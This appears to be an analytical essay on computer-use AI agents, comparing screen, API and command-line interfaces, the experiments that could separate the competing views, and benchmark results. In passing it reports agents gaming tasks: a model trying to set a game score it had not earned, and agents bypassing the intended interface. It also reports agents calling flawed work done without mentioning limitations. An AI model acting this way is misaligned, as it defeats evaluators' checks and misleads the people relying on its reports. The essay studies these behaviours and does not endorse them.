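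Later developments in programming support him. Wiblin could find no progress on continual learning or the other supposed blockers before agents became useful in late 2025. He attributes the change to bigger training efforts, which made mistakes at each step rarer until handing over a well-specified task was quicker than doing it. This could feel sudden because the success rate follows the formula pⁿ. On a 100-action task, increasing reliability per action from 99% to 99.9% raises the success rate from 37% to 90%.

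Karpathy's march of nines also looks less discouraging in this light. Each extra nine of reliability lets an agent attempt tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success. If each nine takes the same amount of work, then with steady work the length of task an agent can finish grows exponentially.

The sceptics still have a good answer, at least to the narrow version of the access claim. In reply, Greenblatt attributes the problem to the model and predicts that training will fix it, thereby conceding that access alone would not.

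They can also say that agents have worked around some deficits more than they have reduced them. An agent can read a codebase in place of months of experience, but it has no similar substitute for learning a client's unwritten preferences. Patel rated models five out of ten on his text tasks in June 2025 and later gave them seven for picking clips, which was progress, but he still hired people. These are one man's rough marks, but they fit the idea that models can get much better at a task while still lacking the ability that decides who gets the job.

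This answer is useful only if the sceptic also names a result that would refute it, as Patel did with the taxes, because otherwise the sceptic can always point to a harder job. The evidence on messy work doesn't yet clearly favour either side. In July 2026 Wiblin judged that agents had gone from failing catastrophically at such work to merely failing, and he knew of no test that could show whether they were improving faster or slower on it than on clean, well-specified tasks.

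## Two further views: the screen is a poor channel, and operating a computer must be trained

Some researchers think pictures and clicks suit people, and that a language model works better through code and APIs. On this poor-channel view, an agent's score at a screen understates what the model can do, so failing there doesn't show that the model lacks some ability. Both sides so far have mostly assumed that it does, because they treat a screen and a mouse as proper access to a computer.

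Others agree that the model lacks something, but think it is something narrower than judgement or memory. On this trained-skill view, operating software is a skill like driving, which people don't learn by memorising a manual.

### Why pictures and clicks suit people better

In *Beyond Browsing*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2024) asked agents to count one user's commits (saved changes) to a project on GitLab, a site where programmers store code. The browsing agent logged in, found the project, opened the list of commits and scrolled. Other people's commits filled the page, and after 15 steps the agent gave up and answered zero. An agent with GitLab's API used three lines of code to fetch the list, filter it by author and count the matching commits.

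The browsing agent read the page's accessibility tree instead of images, so it had no distances to misjudge. Its problem was that the page shows people one screenful at a time.

Screenshots also lose information. Yang, Fan and Huang (2026) complain in *CLI-Anything* that graphical interfaces "compress state into pixels" and hide the structure of the underlying file. A spreadsheet cell that displays 4150 might contain 4150.37 or a formula, and a screenshot of the grid doesn't show which. The file stores the answer as text, which a language model reads well. Yang and colleagues also notice that in many computer-use tasks, a script can check the finished spreadsheet by reading the file, yet the agent has to produce it by clicking. They argue that if a program can inspect a file, a program can often make it too.

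Clicking also takes many small actions. *OpenGCUA* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which GPT-6 Astra had to update the status of 29 sales leads without changing other customer details. The model wrote a 64-line program that made the changes and checked the rest. At three clicks per lead, the same job would take 87 clicks, any of which could go wrong.

Another problem is the delay between seeing and acting. A person watches the screen while moving the mouse, but a model acts on a picture that may be several seconds old. Sending actions in batches saves time but makes this problem worse, because the model has to choose every click before it sees the result of the first. A program can check results between actions. In another of Zhou and colleagues' examples, Astra's program copied an email draft out of the window, compared it with a saved version, and clicked Send only because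 the two matched.

Builders have moved some way towards the view that the screen is a poor channel. OpenAI now recommends that developers using Astra let the model write code instead of returning individual clicks, which reduces the number of round trips. But that code typically uses PyAutoGUI, which moves the mouse, or Playwright, which controls a browser, and the model still inspects screenshots.

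### Steelman Labs and the avoided interface

Steelman Labs, which is developing its own computer-use model, also thinks the usual loop of screenshots and clicks handicaps a model, but it doesn't want agents to use more code. *Computer use is far from solved* (Steelman Labs, July 2026) calls it a "core flaw" that agents mostly avoid the interface.

Its examples come from OSWorld 2.0. To book a hotel suite, GPT-5.5 read the website's source code, found the address that receives bookings, and sent the reservation there directly. When asked to combine two images in GIMP, it wrote a Python script. In a task that involved a game, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to set its score to 150 without earning it.

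Song and colleagues would presumably consider the hotel booking sensible, but Steelman Labs sees it as a detour by a model that can't use a mouse properly, and complains that "we use trillion-scale reasoners to work around clicks". It argues that finding a hidden API is harder than clicking a button, and that going around the interface can have side effects the software's designers never planned for. It proposes separating planning from execution, with a large model deciding what to do and a fast, vision-based model handling the mouse and reacting to changes on the screen at about human speed.

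The examples show that the models avoided clicking, not that they couldn't click. GPT-5.5 may have used the hotel's API because that was easier for it. Steelman Labs cites WebGames as evidence of actual inability. WebGames is a set of simple browser tasks that need ordinary reaction time and motor control. People complete more than 95% of them, and models do far worse. This is good evidence about tasks with moving targets, but it tells us less about booking a hotel, where the button doesn't move.

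The company also called larger models and more tokens a "dead end", but later results count against that claim. In July the best strict completion rate on OSWorld 2.0 was 20.6%. By October Zhou and colleagues had measured 36.6% for Astra using only the graphical interface, and more with code. Their test left out the 26 tasks that need the internet, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but Astra did well without a separate system for the mouse.

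### Software with no other way in

The obvious objection to relying on code is that much software has no interface for code to use. In *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) cite old business systems in finance and healthcare, industrial control systems and many closed-source programs as examples. They add that a screen has useful signals of its own, such as a greyed-out button or a red warning.

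Song and colleagues' own results support the objection. Of 100 tasks they examined, 50 were impossible through APIs alone. The test's imitation of Reddit had only 18 API functions and no way to vote on a post, so they wrote 13 more. They recommended a hybrid agent that can both browse and call APIs, and it did best overall.

Even the hybrid sometimes used the wrong channel. When asked for the email address of a project's most active contributor, it browsed until it ran out of steps, although a single API call would have answered the question. A better channel doesn't help if the model doesn't use it, as Kannegieter said of tools in 2024.

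One reply is that the missing APIs already exist. Tham, Garcia and Hahn (2026) point out in *Internal APIs Are All You Need* that a modern web page has to send requests to its own server, and that software can record and reuse those requests. Tham works for Unbrowse, the company behind a system that does this. The three tested the system only on looking up information, and it falls back on a browser when it has no recorded request to reuse. Websites can also change their internal APIs without notice, and many desktop programs don't have them.

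For desktop programs, Yang and colleagues build command-line versions that run the real application in the background. The 2024 agent that tried GIMP's menus at random could have listed such a tool's commands instead. But someone must first build and test the tool, which *GUI vs. CLI* (2026) identifies as the main obstacle to scaling the approach. Yang and colleagues accept that an agent may still need the screen if a program's state is inaccessible or only the picture shows whether an action worked. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) reports that on phones, the best command-line agents still do worse than the best screen-based ones.

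The balance may shift as companies start to build software for agents. Axios' *Software needs to evolve to make way for the agents* (2026) compares today's agents to self-driving cars on roads built for people. Anthropic says that in Claude Cowork, its office product, Claude currently looks first for a connector to the program it needs, then tries a browser, and operates the screen only as a last resort.

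### A modern Moravec's paradox

Yu Su, who leads research on computer-use agents at Ohio State University, doubts that a better channel would remove the main difficulty. In *Computer Use* (2025) he compares the problem to Moravec's paradox, the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that it is easier to make computers do well on adult intelligence tests than to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. In 1966 an MIT laboratory gave students a summer project to write a program that could describe the objects in an image, but Su notes that image captioning didn't become good enough until the 2010s.

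He saw the same pattern in 2025, when models were solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level but agents completed only 30–60% of mostly simple computer tasks.

The usual explanation for the original paradox is that evolution refined perception over hundreds of millions of years and symbolic thought over at most two million. That can't be the whole explanation for computer use, since people didn't evolve to use a mouse. Designers made graphical interfaces to suit the eyes and hands that evolution had already produced, and on this point Su's argument agrees with the poor-channel view.

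Most of his argument, though, concerns the rules behind the screen. He calls the interface a "lossy rendering of a hidden program", where the hidden program is the business rules and conditions that determine what each action does. Shops differ, for example, in whether they check a postal code as soon as the customer types it or only when the customer submits the order, and in whether they ask for a login before or after payment. An agent has to work out such rules for every site, and they keep changing.

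People learn many of them by doing the work and never write them down. Su gives the example of knowing which approvals a company needs for different kinds of purchase. He also thinks the internet mostly preserves finished work. A model can read millions of research papers without seeing the abandoned drafts and failed experiments behind them.

An agent can't avoid this problem by using code. Su counts APIs and command lines as part of computer use, and an agent that sends an expense claim straight to the server still has to know which approval the claim needs.

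### Practice that hardly anyone had recorded

Developers of trained agents make a similar argument about data. In *UI-TARS*, Qin, Ye and colleagues (2025) write that people have "scarcely recorded" how experts see a screen, reason about it and act on it in one continuous workflow. They trained their agent, from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, to use only screenshots. They rejected HTML and accessibility trees because these differ between platforms, are very long and often require special permissions.

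They did start with text, collecting six million tutorials on using software. They then added records of people and agents carrying out tasks, and had the model practise on hundreds of virtual machines. Annotators marked mistakes in its attempts and supplied the right action. They also demonstrated how to recover from a mistake, and the model trained on pairs of good and bad responses.

Recovery must be trained separately because errors can compound when a model learns only by copying demonstrations. Suppose the model makes a mistake with probability ε at each of H steps. If it always recovers at once, it makes about Hε mistakes. But a mistake can lead to a screen that no demonstrator reached, where the model has nothing to copy. In the worst case, every later step also goes wrong. On average, about half the steps remain when a mistake happens, so the expected number of bad steps can approach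 H²ε/2. With a 1% error rate over 100 steps, that is up to about 50 bad steps instead of one. Hu and colleagues use the general form of this result to argue that agents also need reinforcement learning, because it exposes them to the consequences of their own mistakes.

To record the missing data for *OpenCUA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) wrote a program that captures the screen, mouse and keyboard while people work. They used it to collect 22,625 tasks from more than 140 applications and 190 websites. Earlier projects had required flawless demonstrations, but *OpenCUA* kept the errors so that a model could learn to notice and correct them.

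Su is less confident than these developers that training before release can be enough. He asks whether practice in imitation environments will carry over to real ones, and whether reinforcement learning can teach new concepts or only rearrange existing behaviour. Like Patel, he thinks agents will have to keep learning as they work.

### Two readings of the same record

Both views can explain why models misplaced clicks in 2024. On the poor-channel view, the models often had sensible plans but failed to convert them into the right pixel coordinates. On the trained-skill view, they had too little training in using a computer. Anthropic compared Claude's early trouble with counting pixels to the trouble models have in counting the A's in "banana". That comparison seems to fit the poor-channel view, but training improved Claude's pixel counting enough for it to use a mouse.

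The later scores count against a strong version of the poor-channel view. Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% on OSWorld through the screen, so the channel can't be hopeless, even if the model sometimes used it to open a terminal. The remaining handicap may be mostly time and cost, plus the errors that build up over long tasks.

It's also doubtful that code is a model's natural channel. In a short LessWrong post, Andy Arditi argues that the command line suits language models because it is text. But he adds that models used to be pretty bad at using a computer this way too, and he assumes that developers have since trained them heavily for it. If he's right, models may be better at the command line than at the screen partly because they have had more training on it.

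The trained-skill view easily explains the improvement, since developers spent those years training agents. Su was too pessimistic about how fast agents would improve, at least on short tasks. He thought they might fall short of real autonomy "for years to come", and within about a year the best scores on OSWorld had passed 80%. But OSWorld uses well-known free programs with plenty of public documentation. High scores on it are little evidence that agents can handle the unwritten rules of one company's purchasing system, which were central to his argument.

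A harder problem for the view is that a little practice may only unlock an ability the model already has, as Claude's quick progress after training on a calculator and a text editor suggests. UI-TARS needed far more training, about 50 billion additional tokens, but its developers started from a much smaller model, so it may not be good evidence of how much training Claude needs.

Wang and colleagues' results fit both interpretations. Their models completed only 4.4% of OSWorld's tasks when trained on screenshots paired with the correct actions. Performance improved substantially when they added an explanation to each step, written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, of what was on the screen, what had just changed and what to do next. The explanations may have supplied the part of the skill that recordings of clicks leave out, or connected the clicks to reasoning that the models had already learned from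 text.

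## Which experiments can tell the views apart

Suppose an agent completes 40% of a set of office tasks with only screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. All four views can explain that score. The cause could be crude control of the mouse (the access view), poor judgement or memory (the sceptics), the screen itself (the poor-channel view) or too little practice with software (the trained-skill view). To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter needs at least two scores from conditions that differ in only one respect.

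### Why one score can't show latent ability

Latent ability is ability that a model shows only after someone removes a specific obstacle present under ordinary conditions, without any new training. A claim of latent ability is therefore partly about conditions that nobody has tested yet. A low score on a screen-based task is equally compatible with the model having such an ability and with it having none.

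Psychologists have a similar problem with people, and distinguish competence from performance. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) apply this distinction to language models in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*. They define competence as the capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions, and performance as how well the system actually does. For example, a student who can't solve a problem in her head may solve it with pen and paper. Millière and Rathkopf call the mistake of assuming that failure always shows a lack of competence "auxiliary oversight".

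A good score can also mislead. An agent that passes a "screen" task by opening a terminal has shown little about its use of the screen, just as a student who cheats can perform well without being competent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that a single test can't establish that a capacity is present or absent.

### Changing the interface

One experiment is to give the same model the same tasks through two interfaces, such as screenshots and code. Wu, Tao and Guo (2026) write in *A Decade in a Day* that research on computer-use agents has usually kept the interface fixed and compared agents. They instead kept the agent, task, time limit and checker the same and changed only the release of the program, which the agent controlled through code. They dropped any task that one of the releases couldn't do at all, because a missing feature would otherwise have looked like a bad interface.

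For *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) built their own software so that its buttons and text commands could trigger the same operations. Their tasks, which involved navigating buildings and marking objects in videos, were quite different from office work. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) used tasks closer to office work. Each model attempted 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, both through screenshots and with code tools. The instructions were the same for both methods, although some included actions in the Office interface, such as Cut (Ctrl+X), that don't exist for an agent writing code.

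If a model does better with a new interface, it may have had latent ability, but the interface may also have done part of the task. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, an agent had to colour a map of countries by GDP in QGIS, a mapping program. With an old release, it had to construct eleven value ranges itself, and failed. A newer release has a command that creates all the ranges from a single interval width, and with it the same agent succeeded. Its success shows that it could use the command, but not that it could have constructed the ranges itself.

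The alternative interface can also be less capable than it appears. *GUI vs. CLI* compares screen agents with command-line agents on 440 matched tasks, but the original command-line tools could satisfy only 37.6% of the requirements that the checkers tested. A low score with those tools therefore reflects the tools' limits more than the model's ability.

Averages can also hide some of the effect. *CUA-Universe* (2026) reports how many more of 244 OSWorld tasks agents solve when they have a command line in addition to the screen. This is a net figure, so a gain of ten tasks could mean that the agent solved ten new ones and still solved all the old ones, or that it solved 40 new ones and failed 30 it had solved with the screen alone. In the second case, the command line would have made the agent worse at many tasks, perhaps because the agent used it at the wrong times.

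### Supplying one missing piece

Experimenters can also keep the screen the same and give the agent information it would normally have to work out, such as the exact position of a button. In the earlier spreadsheet task, they could supply the coordinates of cell C7. If the agent then enters the number and saves the file, its only problem was working out where to click. If it still misses the save dialog, it has at least one other problem.

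Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, use this method to study recovery from mistakes. They restore the computer to its state at some point after an agent's mistake and run the agent from there three times, first with no hint, then with a warning that there has been a mistake, and finally with the mistake's location and type as well. If the warning alone helps, the agent had failed to notice the mistake. If the location helps further, the agent had been unable to find it. If the agent fails even with the location, it probably can't repair the mistake.

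The same method can show whether a model fails at a step because it is bad at that step or because it made an error earlier. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (Hu, Potetz and colleagues, 2026) divides questions about images and videos into smaller questions, then gives the model a correct answer, a wrong answer or no answer to each. If a model that seems to reason badly reasons well once it is told what the image shows, the original problem was perception.

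They measure how much a single answer helps with a sufficiency score, which is the share of failures that the answer rescues:

S = (success with the answer − success without it) / (1 − success without it)

In one task, giving a model the answer to one question raised its final accuracy from 0.27 to 0.65, so S = 0.38/0.73, or about 0.52. The model did worse on a different question, so repairing the weakest ability doesn't always raise accuracy the most.

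### Why separate repairs don't add up

Suppose an agent must both perceive and plan correctly to complete a task. It perceives correctly with probability 0.8 and plans correctly with probability 0.6. If the two are independent, it succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.

| Repair | Probability of success | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48 | |
| Perception only | 0.60 | 12 points |
| Planning only | 0.80 | 32 points |
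| Both | 1.00 | 52 points |

In 100 typical runs, perception alone fails in 12, planning alone in 32, and both in 8. Perception fails in 20 runs altogether, but repairing it alone fixes only 12, because the other 8 also need planning repaired. Repairing planning alone fixes 32. The separate gains therefore add up to 44 points, while repairing both gains 52.

A small gain from repairing one part of an agent doesn't show that the part already worked well. If the agent perceived correctly half the time and planned correctly a tenth of the time, it would succeed in 5% of runs, and perfect perception would raise this to only 10%. An experimenter who saw the 5-point gain might conclude that perception was fine, although it had failed in half the runs.

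In practice, perception and planning failures are probably not independent, since an unfamiliar, cluttered program makes both more likely. If all 20 perception failures in the first example happened in runs where planning also failed, the agent would succeed 60% of the time, and repairing perception would not raise that rate.

Giving an agent correct click targets may hardly help even if clicking is a problem, because a second fault could hide the benefit. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), for example, screen-only agents need to get better at finding the controls before checking their work becomes the main obstacle. This complicates the argument between the access view and the sceptics, who may take a small gain as evidence that clicking was never the problem. The benefit also depends on the model. When *FineState-Bench* (2025)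 supplied target locations, one model gained about four times as much as another. GPT-4o produced those locations, so some may have been wrong.

A better way to measure each part is to help the agent with every part and then withdraw that help one part at a time, as Hu, Potetz and colleagues also do. In the invented example, withdrawing only the help with perception lowers success from 1.00 to 0.80, and withdrawing only the help with planning lowers it to 0.60, which are the agent's true success rates for those parts. The method works only if the experimenter can supply everything else correctly. This is feasible for a click target but much harder for the many small judgements in a two-hour task.

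### Changing the model or its training

The remaining design keeps the interface fixed and compares different models, or one model before and after training. Comparing two companies' models is quick but rarely shows why one is better, because they differ in size, training data and much else. Training copies of one model in different ways is more informative. Hu, Li and colleagues trained one copy on recoveries from mistakes and another on the same amount of flawless work, and only the first became better at recovering. This suggests that the improvement didn't come from extra training alone.

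Experimenters also need to test the models' planning and memory on text tasks to separate the sceptics' view from the trained-skill view. If practice with software raises an agent's score while those general abilities stay the same, the result supports the trained-skill view. If computer use improves only when those abilities do, the result supports the sceptics.

Training is a poor way to show latent ability because researchers disagree about whether it releases abilities or creates them. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a problem with five independent steps. A model that gets each step right 30% of the time solves the whole problem about 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵), so it would probably fail 128 times in a row. If training raises its success on each step to 70%, it solves the problem about 17% of the time. They call this a new capability, since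 the model could hardly ever solve the problem before. Someone who thinks training releases abilities could reply that the model already had some ability at every step.

*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls a capability latent if prompting or steering (adjusting the model's internal activity while it runs) can bring it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training. By that standard, improvement after even brief training can't prove that a capability was latent. But if the gains from brief training carry over to many unfamiliar programs, that would still support the broad access view, which allows for some training.

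### What each view predicts

Advocates of the four views mostly haven't stated predictions for these experiments, so the ones below are inferences from their arguments.

| View | Different interface | One missing piece supplied | Different model or training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Adding a usable screen helps a lot; switching from there to code adds little | Correct click targets rescue most failures | A little practice on a few programs carries over to many others |
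| Sceptics | The same lapses of judgement and memory appear with every interface | Click targets help little; a correct plan or the location of a mistake helps more | Scores rise only when planning, memory and checking improve generally |
| Poor channel | Code or APIs help a lot | Click targets and exact cell values help a lot | Better models still do better with code than at a screen |
| Trained skill | Code helps little if the program's rules are just as unfamiliar | An explanation of how the particular program works helps most | Practice with software helps even if general ability stays the same |

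No single column separates all four views. The access and poor-channel views both predict that correct click targets will help, so the experimenter has to change the interface to tell them apart. Supporters of the trained-skill view and sceptics both expect a new interface to help little, and they disagree mainly about training.

The views could also be right about different tasks. A model might need more accurate cursor control in an image editor but better judgement in a purchasing system, and averaging its scores across both would hide this difference.

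### What can spoil the comparison

Changing the interface often means changing the harness too. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, warn that the same model can look competent in one harness and helpless in another. *OpenComputer* (2026) compares screen agents with a command-line agent, but the command-line agent is Claude Code, a complete product with its own harness, so the difference in scores may come from the interface or the harness. Grading errors can also distort the comparison, especially if a checker accepts the usual result of one interface and rejects an equally good result from the other.

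Step limits are another problem, because the same limit can be generous for one interface and tight for another. A script can do in one action what takes dozens of clicks, as in the earlier sales leads example. Artificial Analysis reduces this difference by letting its screen agents send several actions in one turn, with a limit of 120 turns for most tasks. Epoch AI records the step limit, reasoning setting and tools behind each OSWorld 2.0 result, so readers can at least see when two runs had different conditions. Running the agents with several limits would be even better, since a score that is still rising at the highest limit probably understates what the agent can do.

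Agents may also bypass the interface the experiment is supposed to test, as GPT-5.5 did when it booked the hotel through an API. If an agent in the screen condition does this, both conditions partly measure its use of code, and the difference between them shrinks. *GUI vs. CLI* forbids such shortcuts in the agents' instructions, which works only if the agents obey. Artificial Analysis blocks more shortcuts by giving its screen agents no direct access to files. Office for the web also draws much of its interface as an image, so an agent can't read the spreadsheet grid from the page's source code.

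Choosing tasks because an agent failed them creates a subtler bias. *Plover* (2026), which lets people correct an agent's plan while it works, was tested on 38 OSWorld tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had reportedly failed. When the researchers first reran the agent without help, it completed 12 of them. Without that rerun, they could have credited those 12 successes to their system. The agent might also have completed some of the other 26 on another unaided attempt, so a fair test would compare the corrected runs with an equal number of unaided runs.

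Comparing how well models recover from their own failures is unfair because each model starts from a different set of failures. In Hu, Li and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.5 had only 27 failed runs to recover from, while the much weaker OpenCUA-72B had 166. GPT-5.5's failures were probably harder on average, because it had already completed the easier tasks. A fair comparison would start both models from the same failures.

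The top models score 98% on Artificial Analysis' office tasks using only the screen, so a better interface could add at most two points. Most of the points those models still lose come from two tasks that involve following a drawn line, so an experiment on the remaining failures would mainly test that skill. Artificial Analysis considered making tasks harder until a model failed, along with other approaches, but none produced fair tasks that separated the top models' browser skills.

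## What happens when the same model gets a different interface

On the narrow access view, a model with a poor computer interface should improve a lot when it gets a better one. Researchers have been testing this since 2024, and the models that gained the most were mostly those that were bad at using a screen. The best models of December 2026 gain very little, at least on short office tasks.

### Office work with and without the screen

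The newest comparison is the office study that Artificial Analysis published on 8 December 2026. Three models scored 98% using only the screen: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5. With code tools and no browser, the top models scored 2 to 3 points higher, or roughly 100%.

These scores include partial credit, because the grader gives credit for each correct item in a saved file. The strict completion rate of the best models can't be much lower, though. Opus lost points only on the two tasks that involve following a drawn line and scored 100% on the other 50, so it must have finished practically all of those in full.

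Code must have recovered most of the points lost on those two tasks, since the leading models had almost none to gain elsewhere. Code probably helped because an Office file stores a drawn line as coordinates, which a program can follow exactly, whereas an agent working from the screen has to trace the line by eye.

Code made a much bigger difference to cost. An attempt by Terra cost $0.17 in the browser and $0.087 with code, while one by Opus cost $2.90 and $0.94. On 25 longer banking tasks that Artificial Analysis also built, with a median of ten source files each, code cut the cost by about 80% for Terra and 90% for GPT-6 Luna, presumably because an agent using the screen has to page through every document and process a new picture each time.

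Artificial Analysis also identified why seven models lost points. Misread values accounted for 48% to 100% of each model's lost points. Five of the models, including Terra and Opus, lost none to errors in clicking, typing or saving, whereas misplaced clicks were the most common fault on OSWorld in 2024.

A code interface can prevent reading errors because numbers reach the model as text. An agent working from the screen has trouble noticing these errors. If it reads 184 as 134 and enters a total based on that, the cell looks properly filled in and the file saves as usual. Of the 400 finished attempts that lost points, the agents reported 349 as done without mentioning any limitation. Retrying often wouldn't have helped, since for four of the models, 29% to 54% of the losses were on items the model got wrong on every attempt.

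For short, well-specified office jobs, then, working through a screen makes the best models more expensive to run but hides hardly any of their ability. That can't show how much ability the screen hid in 2024, when models were much worse at using it.

### Text instead of pictures in 2024

OSWorld reported the earliest of these comparisons in April 2024. Adding the accessibility tree to screenshots raised GPT-4V's score by 7 points and Claude 3 Opus's from 2.4% to 4.4%, but lowered an early Gemini model's from 5.8% to 3.5%. GPT-4o scored 5.0% with screenshots alone and 11.4% with the tree alone.

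The effect of adding the accessibility tree to screenshots varied widely by kind of task, which the averages don't show. GPT-4o completed 42% of a small group of operating-system tasks with both inputs, compared with 8% from screenshots alone. Many of those tasks need little more than typed commands. On office tasks, it improved only from 3.6% to 6.2%. GPT-4V did slightly worse with the tree on tasks that involved several applications.

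With only screenshots, GPT-4V scored 67 points below people, and adding the accessibility tree closed about a tenth of that gap. The tree is an imperfect substitute for good visual perception, but even if perfect perception had helped three times as much, GPT-4V would still have failed nearly three quarters of the tasks.

### APIs instead of web pages

The access view gets better support from tests on web tasks. Song and colleagues tested GPT-4o on WebArena in 2024. It completed 14.8% of the tasks by browsing, 29.2% through APIs, and 38.9% when it could use both.

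The gain on each site depended heavily on its API. On GitLab, which has 988 well-documented API functions, using APIs raised the score from 12.8% to 43.9%. On the shop-management site, the score fell slightly, from 22.0% to 20.3%. The functions Song and colleagues wrote for the Reddit imitation doubled the API agent's score there, from 9.4% to 18.9%.

One task on the shop site, deleting all the negative reviews of a product, shows why it helped to have both the browser and the API. The browsing agent needed too many steps, and the API agent had no function for finding or deleting reviews. The hybrid agent looked up the product's address through the API and then deleted the reviews in the browser.

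GPT-4o, which failed 85% of the time in a browser, solved 33 of the 50 sampled tasks that could be done through the APIs. This is the best evidence from 2024 that a poor interface was hiding real ability.

One weakness is that those 50 tasks may have been easier than average, since they needed only about two API calls each. Another is that an API can do part of the task for the model, as when a single call finds a GitLab project's most active contributor.

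The harness also changed along with the interface. The API agent could run Python, but the browsing agent couldn't. On the Reddit site, the hybrid agent scored 51.9%, far more than the browsing agent (10.4%) and the API agent (18.9%) combined. Some tasks there probably needed both interfaces, but the hybrid's harness may also have made it better at ordinary browsing. Across all the sites, it succeeded on 25% of the tasks where it chose only to browse, while the browsing agent succeeded on 14.8% of all tasks. However, the tasks where the hybrid only browsed may have been easier.

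### Adding tools to the screen

*OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) kept the screen and added 158 tools, which the model calls through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for calling functions in other software. One tool installs a VS Code extension in a single step instead of the four or more that clicking takes. At every step, the model could choose between a tool and an ordinary click or keystroke.

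The table gives the scores with a limit of 50 steps, each an average of three runs.

| Model | Screen only | Screen and tools | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 12.8% | 25.2% | 12.4 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.3% | 27.2% | 13.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 13.9% | 14.8% | 0.9 points |
| Qwen3-VL | 33.8% | 39.1% | 5.3 points |
| Seed1.5-VL | 34.0% | 38.4% | 4.4 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40.1% | 43.3% | 3.2 points |

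o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were poor at using the screen, and the tools roughly doubled their scores. The effect was larger still with 15 steps, where o3 went from 8.3% to 20.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 was already much better at the screen and gained little.

Qwen2.5-VL started about as low as o3 but hardly gained anything from the tools, and did slightly worse on the tasks where they should have helped. This fits the sceptics' point that a model also has to know when and how to use its tools. Even with the tools, o3 did much worse than Claude Sonnet 4 did without any, so the choice of model mattered more than the interface.

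The tools may also have suited this test unusually well. Jia and colleagues asked o3 to write code for every OSWorld task and turned the 72 solutions that worked into tools. They added others from existing collections, then removed duplicates and tools that fitted only one task.

The gain also depended on how the harness presented the tools. The harness normally showed only the tools for the current application. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was given descriptions of all 158 tools at once, its score with 15 steps fell from 20.5% to 15.5%.

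Claude's "tool invocation rate" of 36.3% depends on how many tasks it completed as well as on how it used tools. Jia and colleagues thought the low rate showed that even the best models used tools too little, but it counts only completed tasks in which the agent also made the expected choice, using a tool where one would help and none otherwise. The rate therefore can't be higher than the completion rate, which was 43.3%. Claude made the expected choice in about 84% of the tasks it completed. It may have neglected useful tools in the tasks it failed, but the 36.3% doesn't establish that.

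### How much of OSWorld needs the screen

Even a "screen-only" score can include a lot of code. Epoch AI roughly estimated how much in its 2025 review of OSWorld, for which one researcher sorted every task and a second checked a random sample.

In one of the 15% of tasks that need only a terminal, the agent has to force-quit a frozen copy of LibreOffice Writer from the command line. In a further 30%, a script can replace much of the clicking. One of these tasks is to fill each blank cell in a spreadsheet with the value above it. The agent has to look at the screen to see which file is open, but a short Python script can do the rest.

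Epoch AI also noticed that agents with code tools scored considerably higher on the leaderboard than agents without them. The agents used different models and frameworks, so the interface may account for only part of the difference.

By Epoch AI's figures, an agent that relied entirely on scripts would score around 45% at most. Claude Fable 5 later scored 86.0% on the leaderboard that Yutori copies. Even if it completed all of the 45% of tasks that suit a terminal or script, it would also have needed to complete 41 of the other 55 in every hundred, or about three quarters of them, mostly by using the graphical interface. This is a rough estimate, because the test has changed somewhat since Epoch AI's review.

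### Commands against clicks in 2026

In some newer comparisons, models do better with a graphical interface. In *GUI vs. CLI*, GPT-5.4 passed 59.1% of 440 desktop tasks by clicking and typing, but only 24.3% with command-line tools. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 55.9% and 24.3%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 49.1% and 25.2%.

The rules explain much of this. The command-line agents had to use a fixed set of tools and weren't allowed to edit files with their own scripts. GPT-5.4 passed 61.1% of the spreadsheet tasks at the screen but none from the command line. A few lines of Python could have made many of the spreadsheet edits, so the zero reflects the tools and the rules more than the model. On tasks in Godot, a program for making games, GPT-5.4 did slightly better with commands (89.5%) than at the screen (84.2%).

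To measure how much the tools limited GPT-5.5, the researchers had it repair them until they could produce everything the checkers tested for. Its score with commands rose from 48.2% to 69.3%. This is a generous estimate of the tools' effect, because GPT-5.5 used the checkers to guide the repairs. Missing commands can't have been the only problem, because GPT-5.5 still failed 31% of the tasks after the repairs, and its score on spreadsheets fell from 47.2% to 41.7%.

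Even with the original tools, GPT-5.5 passed about twice as many tasks as GPT-5.4. It passed nearly half the tasks in full, although the tools reliably covered little more than a third of the checkers' requirements. A capable model can evidently get more out of poor tools than you would expect from their coverage.

They also gave the screen agent step-by-step instructions for 176 tasks, naming the menus, dialog boxes and order of actions. GPT-5.4's pass rate rose only from 59.7% to 60.2%, though it took about a fifth less time. This counts against the trained-skill view, which predicts that explaining how a program works should help a lot. GPT-5.4 seems to have already known most of the procedures, or worked them out as it went, and to have failed mainly in carrying them out. But the instructions dealt with menus, whereas Su was more concerned with a company's unwritten rules.

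The screen's advantage was much smaller when agents could write their own scripts. In *OpenComputer*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 67.2% of 343 tasks when it could combine command-line tools with Bash and Python, compared with 73.0% at the screen, and it took 141 seconds per task instead of 622. *GUI vs. CLI* drew on the same collection of tasks but rewrote them, so its 24-point gap for the same model isn't strictly comparable with this 6-point gap. Even so, the freedom to write scripts probably explains much of the difference.

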